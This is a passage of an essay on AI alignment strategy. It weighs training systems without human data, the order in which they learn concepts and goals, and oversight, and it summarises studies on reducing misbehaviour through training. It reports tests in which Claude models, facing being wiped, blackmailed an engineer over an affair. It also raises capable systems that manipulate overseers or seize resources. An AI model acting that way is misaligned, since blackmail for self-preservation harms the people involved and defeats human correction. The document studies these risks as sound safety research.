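The order of training might matter as much as the amount. Carlsmith points out that today's language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early, before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. A model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having these concepts so early makes it more likely that the model's motives will be built from them. He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have aimed our ancestors directly at spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. Evolution instead gave them desires for things like food and sex, and people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

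If he is right, a model that received its human data late might already have motives that came from other sources, such as keeping a certain measurement high. It could then learn what honesty is and use that knowledge to serve those motives, without coming to value honesty.

However, this is a problem only for systems that acquire goals early, such as the agent in the plan David Silver's company has announced, which would learn from rewards from the beginning. Builders could instead train a pure predictor on data without humans, then add the human data, and only then train the system to act. The system would still learn human concepts before it acquired goals, though these concepts would be newer and probably less developed than its physical ones.

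Some experimental evidence suggests that what a model learns relatively late, just before its behavioural training, can affect the values it adopts from that training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. But the models had learned from human text from the start, so they already understood the documents. A model that had never encountered a human value might learn much less from them.

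### What late data gives up

Once the human data is added, most of the safety reasons for leaving it out no longer apply, because the finished system models people. Builders would still keep some advantages. They could test the system's engineering before it had any information about its testers. They would also know when the human concepts entered the network, and could compare copies from before and after to see what had changed. It is uncertain how much this would help, because the new concepts might consist of small changes spread across many existing ones. Builders could also limit what they added. Tables of limb lengths would be of very little use to a system for deceiving anyone, but data about preference and consent would be more useful for that.

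Scott Garrabrant, who first made the case against human models with Ramana Kumar, now considers oversight the strongest part of that case. He thinks people might learn to tell whether a very capable system is thinking about physics or about humans, but he has little hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about humans is trying to help or manipulate them. On this view, adding human data late gets the system thinking about humans, so its overseers lose the one check that might have worked.

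Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued the other side with Garrabrant. Shah agrees that a system is harder to oversee when its work involves people, but he is more hopeful that oversight can succeed. He argues that a system kept strictly free of human models could not receive feedback on its reasoning, because such feedback reveals how people think. It would have to learn to reason by trial and error, and might end up reasoning in ways that nobody could follow. Garrabrant agrees that this is a risk, but considers it different in kind from the risk of manipulation, so that neither obviously outweighs the other.

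Shah thinks a system that knows only science may well be safer while it is somewhat smarter than people. But if it had goals and were far more intelligent, it would have reasons to acquire resources, and would learn about the humans who stood in its way. It would then have a model of people without having been trained in how to treat them. Garrabrant doesn't want to leave humans out forever either, because at some point human values have to shape the future. He sees systems without human models as a way to get useful scientific work done first. Neither expects the approach to succeed, but Garrabrant thinks it is worth pursuing because he is pessimistic about the alternatives.

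### Models that have the concepts already

Today's language models have many human concepts, but this doesn't ensure that they act as humans want. In one set of tests, Claude models played an AI agent in a fictional company. The agent might learn, for example, that an engineer who was about to wipe it was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In a typical passage of reasoning, the model wrote that its plan could be considered blackmail, called it an ethical grey area, and went ahead. It had the concept of blackmail, since it applied the word correctly to its own plan.

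Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts to correct this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

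However, the model trained on near-copies of the tests did not improve on broader audits. Another set of training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the AI itself was never tempted. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the original tests as it did with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it did better on the audits. The quality of the advice was important. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

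In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The researchers conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating it, and that doing both works best. They warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

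A system can therefore represent a concept without acting on it. But the methods that generalised best all relied on concepts the model already had. Advice about a dilemma can teach a model something general only if the model understands what is at stake. A model trained without human data would be limited to something like the first method, which rewarded particular actions in particular situations and generalised least.

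Attempts to aim models at what humans want have had mixed results, even with models that have read most of the internet. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that the newest models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to look inside a model to learn why it misbehaved.

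Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in his exchange with Wentworth. He doubted that current training methods could reliably point an AI at what its builders intended, even if that could be stated fairly briefly in the AI's own concepts, and he guessed that more of their disagreement lay here. Wentworth replied that he doubts it too. He puts his hopes in other techniques, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and changing what it searches for. This would not rely on training to generalise, but researchers would need to find a variable inside the model that stood for the new target. In a model trained without human data, they could find a variable for the voltage on a wire, and perhaps one for what some agent wants, but not one for consent.
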